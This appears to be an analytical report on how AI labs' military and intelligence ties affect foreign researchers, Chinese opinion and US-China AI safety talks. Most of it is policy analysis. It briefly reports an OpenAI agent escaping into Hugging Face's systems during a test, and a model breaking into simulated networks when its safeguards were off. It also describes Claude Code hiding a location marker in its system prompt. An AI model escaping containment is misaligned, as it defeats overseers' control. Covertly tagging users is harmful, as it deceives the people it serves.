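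The evidence on academics who don't work at a lab is only anecdotal. If a professor in Lyon decides not to apply for OpenAI's research credits, nobody announces it. Refusals to share data are just as hard to count, so nobody knows how common either is.

An older survey suggests that many researchers would have reservations about working with labs that do military work. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, and moderate trust in most Western technology companies. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, especially logistics. The survey dates from 2019, before any of the labs' current contracts, and it did not ask whether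 respondents would refuse to work with a company that supplied an army.

European universities have become warier of American partners in general. Mayrhofer mentioned a report that a Belgian university had warned its staff about working with American colleges. Ghent University gave such a warning because of threats to academic freedom under Trump and the risk of trouble at the border, according to The Brussels Times' *Ghent University warns against collaborating with US under Trump*. A Ghent researcher who now avoids OpenAI might be reacting to these concerns rather than to the company's military work.

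Universities may keep working with institutions they have publicly promised to cut ties with. Dozens of European universities pledged to stop or suspend cooperation with Israeli institutions over the war in Gaza. *Revealed* (Maggiore, Maltepioti and colleagues, 2026) found that many have since joined new EU-funded research projects with Israeli partners. Anger about Gaza has been much more visible on European campuses than anger about AI labs' Pentagon contracts. If it did not end those partnerships, an open letter against OpenAI would be weak evidence that researchers had stopped working with the company.

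### Cooperation that continued

In March 2026, the month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Claude in Iran, Anthropic announced a collaboration with the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney. Anthropic says it is giving Garvan a large amount of Claude credits for genomics research. The timing suggests that neither the war nor Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon deterred the institute. But Anthropic had just refused a Pentagon demand, which may have improved its reputation among scientists, so a similar agreement with OpenAI that month would have been stronger evidence that military work does not deter foreign researchers.

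Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has kept working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before release, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on simulated company networks with the model's safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. The institute reported that the model broke into the hardest network in every completed run, so working closely with OpenAI has not stopped the institute from publishing alarming results.

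The institute is a poor guide to what university researchers think. It belongs to the government of a close American ally and does security work itself, so it has little reason to object to the labs' military customers. It also relies on the labs for access to unreleased models it wants to test.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about 30 countries, involves more independent academics. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, signed the KAIST boycott in 2018, but the AI labs have still contributed to the review. Its second edition came out in February 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's classified deal, so it can't show whether that deal changed anyone's willingness to cooperate. Bengio's signing the boycott is compatible with his chairing the review, since a scientist can refuse to help build a weapon and still want its makers to explain the risks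 of their models.

### The dispute in Copenhagen

The most prominent quarrel between a lab and foreign scientists in 2026 was over a claimed scientific discovery, not military work. On September 23 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company compared the system's layout to that of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. It said Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

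Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had been studying the same enzymes for four years. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that his team had often used Claude in that work and had given it important findings. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

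In *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a *New York Times* story carried by *The Irish Times*, Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If that is true, two groups may have found the same thing independently. Scientists outside the company cannot check Anthropic's account, so the dispute is about trust even if Anthropic did nothing wrong.

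Mestre worried that a company whose tool he used had become his competitor. Any lab that does its own biology research could cause the same worry, even if it has never worked for a military. For most scientists, losing credit for four years of work is also a more immediate danger than the NSA reading their notes on viruses. Anthropic had worked for American intelligence agencies since 2024, and the Copenhagen team still shared unpublished findings with Claude, though the team may not have known or thought about the intelligence work.

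A scientist who fears either danger can take the same precautions: keep unpublished results out of Claude, or run an open-weight model on the university's own computers. If European biologists used Claude less this autumn, the enzyme dispute would be at least as good an explanation as the Pentagon.

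## How do people in China see the labs' defense ties?

Anthropic has few customers to lose in China because it does not sell Claude there. Since 2025 it has also refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies in other countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives "national security reasons" for the policy. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China either, and the Chinese government blocks Google's services. The labs would therefore rarely lose sales if people in China trusted them less. But officials there could become less willing to cooperate with the labs, and researchers less willing to believe what the labs say about safety.

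Much of the Chinese criticism of American labs in 2026 was about things other than defense work, although fear of that work should be stronger in China than almost anywhere else. American forces prepare for a possible war over Taiwan, so an engineer in Shanghai has more reason than one in Toronto to worry about what the Pentagon does with ChatGPT.

### What Chinese commentators made of the Pentagon dispute

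Chinese commentators enjoyed Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* analyzes articles from official, semi-official and social media. Some outlets described Anthropic as a longtime promoter of a "China AI threat narrative" and noted with glee that Washington had now restricted the company on national security grounds.

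Several commentators blamed the labs themselves for strengthening the government's claim to control AI, because they had told Washington it was vital to national security. Others argued that a company can choose whether to work for an army but cannot dictate how the army uses its product. They also saw a contradiction between Anthropic's wish to help the United States win a race for military AI and the constitution it wrote for Claude, which is meant to stop Claude from harming people.

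Gao Lingyun, a Chinese scholar, said national security had become a "political tool" for making companies serve the government's interests. Commentators also asked how far anyone could trust American AI if the US government had the legal power to compel access to it, a concern Americans often raise about Chinese technology.

The Atlantic Council doesn't say how many articles it read or how it chose them. It also warns that Beijing benefits from making American AI policy look chaotic and American military AI look dangerous. But Chatham House and Kat Duffy, neither of whom writes under Chinese censorship, made a very similar argument about the US government's coercion of Anthropic.

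### Is American law as bad as Chinese law?

American officials have long warned that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to help its intelligence services. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Beijing denies that it makes companies spy abroad, but American officials cited the law as a main reason for keeping Huawei out of 5G networks.

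The Pentagon dispute is a poor example of the same problem. Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth disagreed about what the Pentagon could do with a model it was already using, not about other users' chats with Claude. Hegseth also punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on the model's use but never forced it to drop them. Section 702, the American law that does reach foreigners' data, applies whether or not a lab has a defense contract.

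Companies have much more room to resist government demands in the United States than in China. They can challenge a Section 702 directive before a judge. Yahoo challenged a directive under an earlier surveillance law, but lost. Anthropic sued the government over Hegseth's measures and won one of its two cases. The Chinese law gives companies no comparable way to contest a demand before an independent court, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Alibaba would be very unlikely to sue China's defense ministry and publish statements about it. The Chinese law also covers every organization and citizen, while Section 702 directives go only to communications providers.

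These differences matter less to a user in Shanghai than to one in Chicago. Section 702 targets foreigners abroad, and a lab's right to object helps them only if the lab exercises it. The Snowden leaks also provided stronger public evidence of spying through American companies than there is against Huawei. That may be partly because nobody has leaked Chinese intelligence files on the same scale.

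Chinese commentators are right that US law exposes foreigners to secret demands for their data, but they are wrong if they mean that companies are as powerless to resist those demands in the US as in China.

### Officials fear Mythos

Chinese officials have a more specific fear, that someone will use Anthropic's Mythos model to break into Chinese networks. Bloomberg reported this on August 4, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said officials saw Mythos and other advanced American models as potential offensive weapons. The officials also questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for "normal purposes", in the wording of OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*.

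The fear is reasonable. Mythos is extremely good at finding software weaknesses, and the NSA reportedly uses it. Chinese companies run some of the same software as American ones, but Anthropic's policy keeps them from using Mythos to find the flaws first.

Defense work explains part of this fear. Even if Anthropic refused all military and intelligence customers, Beijing could worry that Washington would get hold of the model anyway. But a model the NSA already uses is more alarming than one it might someday obtain. Defense work doesn't explain the complaint about access, which would remain if Anthropic stopped working for the NSA.

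Bloomberg's sources said Beijing planned no immediate action against Anthropic or any other American lab. Officials were preparing sanctions and other restrictions in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, so a trade dispute would trigger them rather than the labs' defense work. Sanctions would do little immediate damage to Anthropic's sales, since it does not operate in China.

The timing calls for some caution because Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States on September 24, and Chinese officials may have wanted Washington to hear their concerns before negotiating. The story was also somewhat embarrassing for Beijing. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasts these private worries with China's year-long campaign to present itself as the champion of open AI.

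Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military, and that people had to be careful. His warning applies to OpenAI and Google as much as to Anthropic. InternetUA's summary gives no example of a lab sharing such data.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

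Around July 1, security researchers revealed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had been secretly checking whether its users were in China. It checked whether the computer's clock was set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone, according to the security company Malwarebytes. The Chinese cybersecurity company Antiy reported in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* that it also looked for certain proxy addresses and the names of Chinese AI services.

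Claude Code recorded the result in its system prompt, the standing instructions it sends to the model with the user's request, by changing the date format and replacing an apostrophe with a nearly identical one that has a different character code. A programmer reading the prompt would see ordinary English, but Anthropic's servers could detect the changes.

On July 8, a Chinese government vulnerability database published a warning that Claude Code contained a "security backdoor". Several English-language reports called the database the National Vulnerability Database. TechNews' *稱 Claude Code 藏後門，工信部公告建議中國使用者解除安裝* (2026) gives its name as the Common Network-product Vulnerability DataBase (NVDB) and says it belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the industry regulator. It is separate from a similarly named database with links to the Ministry of State Security, China's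 main civilian intelligence agency.

*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the notice covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, released between April and late June. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports that, according to the NVDB, code in these versions could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent. The NVDB told users to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without that code. A regulator that thought Anthropic was spying for the Pentagon would be unlikely to have recommended the latest version of Claude Code.

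The NVDB also warns about AI tools unrelated to Anthropic. The Chinese news site Huanqiu mentions the NVDB's safety advice on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

Anthropic admitted adding the code. One of its engineers called the marker "an experiment we launched in March", Malwarebytes reports. The aim was to stop unauthorized resellers and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. After the NVDB's warning, the company said that people in China were never supposed to use Claude Code. Anthropic presumably hid the check because resellers who knew about it would have evaded it. But ordinary users didn't know about it either, so they had no chance to object.

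"Backdoor" is probably the wrong word, because it usually means a hidden way into a system, and this was a hidden marker on outgoing messages. Antiy found good evidence that the marker existed, but not enough to call it spyware or to accuse Anthropic of stealing code. It could not tell what Anthropic's servers did with the marker. Antiy called it a "backdoor risk", which it said matched the Chinese authorities' assessment.

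No known facts connect the marker to defense work, but Antiy argues that Anthropic's "deep integration with U.S. intelligence agencies" will make professional users everywhere suspect something worse. Defense work could plausibly cause distrust in this way. An apology might have been enough from a company with no intelligence customers, but Anthropic's ties make an innocent explanation harder to believe.

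Even so, Antiy says the main issue is that Anthropic blocks people because of where they live. It argues that models trained on the whole world's knowledge should be available to everyone. Antiy analyzes the incident from the standpoint of China's national security and concludes that China should develop its own AI faster. As a Chinese security company, Antiy would probably benefit from that.

On July 2, before the regulator acted, Alibaba told employees that they could not use Claude Code in the office from July 10, because it had put the program on its list of high-risk software. The *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, reported the internal notice in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026). AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) also reported the ban, citing a person familiar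 with the order.

Alibaba gave security as its reason, and a company would have good cause to drop a program that secretly labels its staff. But Alibaba also had other grievances. Its Qwen models compete with Claude, and Anthropic had accused the Qwen team of misusing Claude's answers to train its models. The Pentagon had also listed Alibaba among companies it says support the Chinese military.

### Anthropic's own policy on China

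People in China have several reasons to dislike Anthropic that don't involve the Pentagon. Besides blocking Chinese-controlled companies, it has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

On May 14, 2026, the company published a policy paper called *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*. In one scenario, the United States stays 12 to 24 months ahead of China and largely sets the rules for AI. In the other, the two countries are about equal. Anthropic prefers the first and proposes three policies to bring it about:

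- tighter controls on AI chips bound for China
- less access to American models for Chinese labs, with penalties for distillation
- a bigger effort to promote American AI in other countries

The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied in June. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* argues that Anthropic charges far more than its Chinese competitors and wants Washington to hold them back. It mentions that the company had advertised for "geopolitical analysts" at salaries of up to $295,000, but it doesn't mention Anthropic's defense work. Press reports that American forces had used Claude to identify targets in Iran were only three months old, and a writer trying to discredit the company could easily have used them.

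On August 30, Yuyuantantian published a harsher attack titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Yuyuantantian is a social media account that is linked to the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post said American proposals for "control" were really an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". Two weeks later, the Foreign Ministry criticized Amodei for asking Washington to curb China's AI while calling for a worldwide slowdown, according to ABC13 Houston's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

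### A DeepSeek researcher's post

Some Chinese AI researchers are at least as angry as the state media. On September 13, Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for DeepSeek's models, published a blog post about living with AI that may soon do his job better than he does. He feared that a few companies would keep the best systems for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with weak ones.

Zhang (2026) translates parts of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Liu writes that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. He "especially" doesn't want Anthropic to control it, which he says would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

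The post spread widely. Readers on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, where many Chinese technologists talk, overwhelmingly supported Liu, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Several large news sites, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. Zhang is worried because Chinese researchers have closer contact with American AI circles than almost anyone else in the country, and they are starting to conclude that their American counterparts are motivated only by hostility to China.

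The passages Zhang translates are about who will get to use advanced AI, despite the comparison with the atomic bomb. None of them mentions the Pentagon. Liu says he stays at DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

Zhang also writes that, at a machine learning conference in Seoul last summer, she explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he sincerely prefers them to authoritarian governments. The man was baffled that the reason could be so simple. She says political analysts in Beijing tend to look for commercial or strategic motives instead, while technologists had assumed until recently that Americans in their field shared their ideals.

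The table compares the complaints of these groups and how much they have to do with defense work.

| Who | Main complaint | Part played by defense work |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cited by Bloomberg | Mythos could be used against China, and China can't have it | Large |
| The NVDB | Claude Code secretly tracked its users | None stated |
| State media since May | Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese AI | Small |
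| Scholars such as Wu and Gao | Washington uses companies for its own ends | Large |
| Antiy | Anthropic blocks users by country | Makes other suspicions worse |
| Liu and his supporters | A few companies will control the best AI | None mentioned |

Chinese officials and scholars who think about national security worry about the labs' defense work, while people who build AI in China are angrier about being shut out. These complaints overlap because Anthropic's work for US agencies and its support for chip controls both follow from the belief that democracies should have the most powerful AI. A Chinese researcher may therefore see the two as one policy, though Anthropic sees them as separate.

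### Why not OpenAI or Google?

Defense work does not seem to be the main cause of Chinese anger at Anthropic. If it were, OpenAI and Google should attract more anger than Anthropic, because they now do more for the Pentagon. Anthropic should also have become less unpopular as it lost its Pentagon business between March and October, but the attacks on it got worse.

People in China don't necessarily trust OpenAI. Liu doesn't, and some of his supporters condemned both companies. OpenAI has also been hostile to Chinese competitors. In March 2025 it told the US government that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has lately been more diplomatic. In September he told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). OpenAI also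 releases some models that anyone can download, which partly addresses Liu's complaint.

None of the critics above singles out Google, probably partly because it has said less than Anthropic about containing China. Another reason may be that Anthropic's Claude Code is popular among Chinese programmers, and people pay more attention to a company whose product they use.

Mythos makes this comparison less conclusive. Anthropic has lost most of its Pentagon work, but the NSA's reported use of Mythos is the kind of defense work that should frighten Beijing most. Chinese officials could therefore have good military reasons to single out Anthropic, even if Liu and the state newspapers mainly object to something else.

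Ordinary people in China do not seem to object to military AI in general. Chinese respondents supported it more than anyone else in the nine-country survey described earlier, though they may well have been thinking of their own army.

### What censorship hides

Liu breaks off a passage about communism because he worries it won't get past the censors. His post was still online five days later, and DeepSeek had neither supported it nor asked him to take it down, according to Zhang. The authorities evidently tolerated it, but we can't tell from this how many of his colleagues agree with him.

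People in China can safely write that the Pentagon misuses Claude, but it is much riskier to discuss what Chinese labs do for the People's Liberation Army, or to say that Amodei is right to fear that the Communist Party will use AI for repression. Published opinion therefore probably makes Chinese researchers look more united against Anthropic than they are.

But censorship can't explain why so many of the attacks leave out defense work, because Chinese censors have no obvious reason to protect the reputation of a company that supplies the NSA. When a state newspaper attacks Anthropic without mentioning its military customers, the writers most likely either thought other complaints would be more persuasive or cared more about them.

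Programmers' behavior is harder to censor than their opinions. AsiaOne reports that Claude Code became popular in China even though Anthropic forbids its use there. People reach it through VPNs, which disguise their location, or through companies that resell access. Anthropic says that one reseller network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, though some of the network's traffic came from labs copying Claude's answers. Chinese programmers who used resellers were sending their code to a lab that worked for American intelligence agencies, through middlemen they had even less reason to trust.

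## Have defense ties weakened the labs' standing in safety talks with China?

The United States and China discuss AI safety in three kinds of talks. Track 1 talks are between governments, so labs aren't included, although officials may ask them for advice. Track 1.5 talks bring officials together with private experts, who can include lab employees. Track 2 talks are only among private experts. Lab employees can take part fully in these, but no participant can commit a government to anything.

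A lab has good standing if Chinese participants invite it to talks, believe what it says about dangerous AI and take its proposals seriously. The labs have few customers in China, so standing is most of what they could lose there by doing defense work. Other countries could also be worse off if the labs lost standing, because the labs know more than the American or Chinese government about how their models go wrong.

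### Talks among private experts

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Some of the work is basic, such as reports on terminology that help both sides use words in the same sense.

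Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, writes that think tanks, scholars and retired military officers can use Track 2 talks to discuss risks, ethics and decisions in a crisis. He does not list AI companies, but a dialogue about military AI that includes retired officers would be unlikely to exclude a lab just for supplying an army.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio. It is unclear how often people from American labs attend.

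Labs did join another private series of talks. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts, some from Tsinghua, twice in Geneva in 2023. OpenAI still banned military uses then, and US agencies had not started using Claude. The best test of defense work's effect would be whether Chinese experts were still willing to meet the same labs in 2026. But such meetings are confidential, and a lab that was no longer invited would have little reason to announce it.

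### Official talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they discussed its risks and how countries should govern it. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold another AI dialogue for more than two years, though both said after a 2025 summit in Busan that they would keep cooperating on AI.

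Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks, but both governments made that harder over the summer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would later lead the talks for the United States, suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and a Chinese government database carried a warning for programmers about Claude Code.

On August 30 Yuyuantantian, the state-linked account that attacked Anthropic in the same period, set conditions for the talks. Deccan Chronicle reports that the account wanted the United States to prove, before any "substantive" discussions, that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. "The same" presumably means the rules Washington wants Chinese companies to follow. The account also wanted both sides to agree on where genuine security threats end and "mere technological competition" begins.

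These conditions are about regulation and trade. An American lab could pass every audit and continue to supply the Pentagon.

Beijing joined AI talks without waiting for new safety and audit rules for American labs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held the first new round in September, as part of their regular trade negotiations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On September 24, the day China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. His statement contained no promise of new rules for the labs.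 Either Beijing had dropped its conditions or it didn't consider this round substantive.

Xi was visiting Washington at the time, and by the end of the visit both governments had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

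### What happened in November?

Both governments said the next round would take place in November. Yuyuantantian had become more optimistic by then. In Yuyuantantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account reports speaking to a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and leading participants in Track 2 talks. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that the November round would deal with specific problems. The account suggested three:

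- what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control
- which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and bring in more countries

Bessent's agenda was similar in places. He wanted to discuss how to check advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By November 17 the governments had not announced a date for the talks, nor had they said who would staff the incident channel or how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert.

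Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on November 10 that the United States and China had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of November 28, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

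Searches turned up no report that the November round took place or that the incident channel is running. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### Three views of the labs' role

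Observers disagree about how the labs' ties to the US military have affected safety talks with China. The table lists three positions and the evidence we would expect to see if each were right.

| Position | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Defense ties make a lab's safety proposals look like containment | Talks suffer after big defense deals, and the labs that do most for the military get the coldest reception |
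| Powerful models with military value bring Beijing to the table | Beijing becomes keener to talk after such models appear |
| Governments decide, so a lab's standing matters little | Talks depend on relations between the governments, whatever China thinks of the labs |

These positions can all be partly true. A model could frighten Beijing into talking to Washington and also make it distrust the company that built the model.

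### Do defense ties make safety proposals look like containment?

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that defense ties can weaken the labs' standing in safety talks with China. The essay criticizes Anthropic for combining two claims: that advanced AI needs strict safety rules, and that the United States and its labs should keep a decisive lead over China. The more dangerous AI seems, the stronger the argument for denying it to China. Chinese officials may then conclude that American labs are part of a national security project and that their safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

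The essay says this will happen if the United States treats advanced AI only as an advantage to keep from China. In that case, Beijing will see "every U.S. lab-government tie as evidence of containment". So the policy of denial makes defense work look worse than it otherwise would.

Some people already interpret safety proposals this way. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organization that China launched in July. But Roytburg thinks the warning was about American chip controls and about rules that would favor a few top models over open-source ones, neither of which depends on the labs' defense work.

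Chinese experts also have good reason to be careful about what they tell an American lab. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese researcher would therefore be unwise to speak freely about the weaknesses of China's models to a company whose engineers reportedly work at the NSA.

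The timing of the talks doesn't fit the containment theory well. The two-year pause began before the Pentagon signed its contracts with the four labs in July 2025. It ended after OpenAI's classified deal and press reports that American forces had used Claude in Iran. The Cairo Review also mentions reports in early June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It is hard to think of defense work that would offend Beijing more, but the official dialogue still went ahead in September.

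OpenAI now does more for the Pentagon than Anthropic does, but it has been more willing to include China. Its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested that the United States use its lead to build a global AI safety body, possibly with China as a member. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

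Yuyuantantian also sought out a former OpenAI engineer weeks after it attacked Anthropic. This is only slight evidence that OpenAI is more welcome in China, because the engineer had left the company and the account may have wanted a critic.

China would probably resist Lehane's idea of a body led by Washington even if OpenAI had never worked for the Pentagon. A foreign ministry spokesperson said China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

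In the talks described above, there is no case of China withdrawing an invitation, excluding a lab or rejecting a lab's proposal because of defense work. This is weak evidence that defense work did no harm, because labs have no seat in official talks to lose, and the organizers of a private meeting can exclude a lab by not inviting it.

### Why researchers meet less often

Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than they used to. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue with Brookings, describes the problem in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She says experts need to be able to disagree openly without political or regulatory trouble or damage to their own or their employers' reputations, and to attend technical discussions without worrying that it will make later travel harder. She recommends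 meeting online or in third countries.

Xiao thinks politics is a bigger obstacle than technical disagreement. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to stop presenting every advance in AI as part of a contest between the two countries. She also lists recent causes of distrust, including American restrictions on Chinese robots and the Chinese warning about Claude.

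She does not name the labs' defense work among the causes. She counts two June documents from the Trump administration among the "encouraging signs" that both governments take AI safety seriously. By her description, those documents place AI safety within national security, cover military uses and promote close cooperation between the government and companies. She would probably not welcome them if she thought military ties had ruined the labs' standing.

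Xiao wants the talks to succeed, so she has a reason to leave out complaints that might annoy American readers. Her remark about reputations could also apply to a Chinese professor who doesn't want colleagues to see him with a Pentagon supplier, though she doesn't say so.

Defense work could also reduce contact from the American side, even when Chinese researchers trust their American counterparts. US government employees and contractors with security clearances have to report continuing relationships with foreign nationals. An engineer who needs a clearance for a lab's classified work might skip a workshop with Chinese researchers to avoid the reporting. It is unclear how many people have stayed away for this reason.

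### Did Mythos bring Beijing to the table?

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, about five weeks before the summit where Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks. The Cairo Review says AI talks were on the summit's agenda "primarily because of Mythos". This fits the later report that Chinese officials feared the model as a potential weapon. On this view, China becomes more willing to talk when a lab builds a model that militaries and intelligence agencies want.

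There are other explanations. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that concerns about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. Mythos may have contributed to those concerns, but so did other events. During a test this summer, an OpenAI agent escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team from using them against the attack, so the team used an open model from China. The incident, which had nothing to do with defense work, gave both countries a practical reason to talk about accidents.

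It is also unclear whether Beijing was the side that needed persuading. Mythos may have changed minds in Washington as much as in Beijing. Xiao says China had consistently asked for substantive technical talks, though she admits it had not published a clear agenda. Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, the same week Bessent was proposing an incident channel to China.

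Even if Mythos did lead China to join safety talks, Anthropic's government contracts may have contributed little, because Beijing would have reason to fear the model whether or not a US agency used it.

A country can negotiate out of fear without trusting anyone. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while pointing missiles at each other. China could discuss Mythos with Washington for years and still ignore everything Anthropic says about safety.

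### Do the labs matter if governments decide?

The official record fits this position best. A treasury secretary and a vice premier led the September talks as part of a trade negotiation, and the main agreements came at summits between the two presidents. China's foreign ministry criticized Anthropic's Dario Amodei in mid-September, but Anthropic's bad reputation in Beijing evidently wasn't enough to stop the Chinese government from holding the dialogue.

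Trade disputes are a more obvious threat to the talks. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Xiao had warned against this kind of measure just before a dialogue. The presidents met anyway, and no evidence shows that the restrictions delayed the November round. But they are at least as plausible a reason for a delay as the labs' work for the Pentagon.

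Some of what the governments discussed resembles what the labs had asked for. On September 23, Amodei told the Security Council that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check each other's promises, and finally create a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. But Bessent had already announced the hotline plan by September 21, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), so the idea can't have come from the speeches. The labs may have suggested it privately before then.

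The agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions was more likely modeled on the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons than on Anthropic's red line on fully autonomous weapons, which it also resembles a little. Sun had proposed extending the 2024 agreement to other strategic weapons.

The US government doesn't separate the labs from its rivalry with China either. In the same interview where he praised the agreement on military AI, Bessent said American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Because Bessent runs the safety talks, Chinese officials could conclude from this remark that the labs are on the American side, even without considering their Pentagon contracts.

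### When a lab's word would matter

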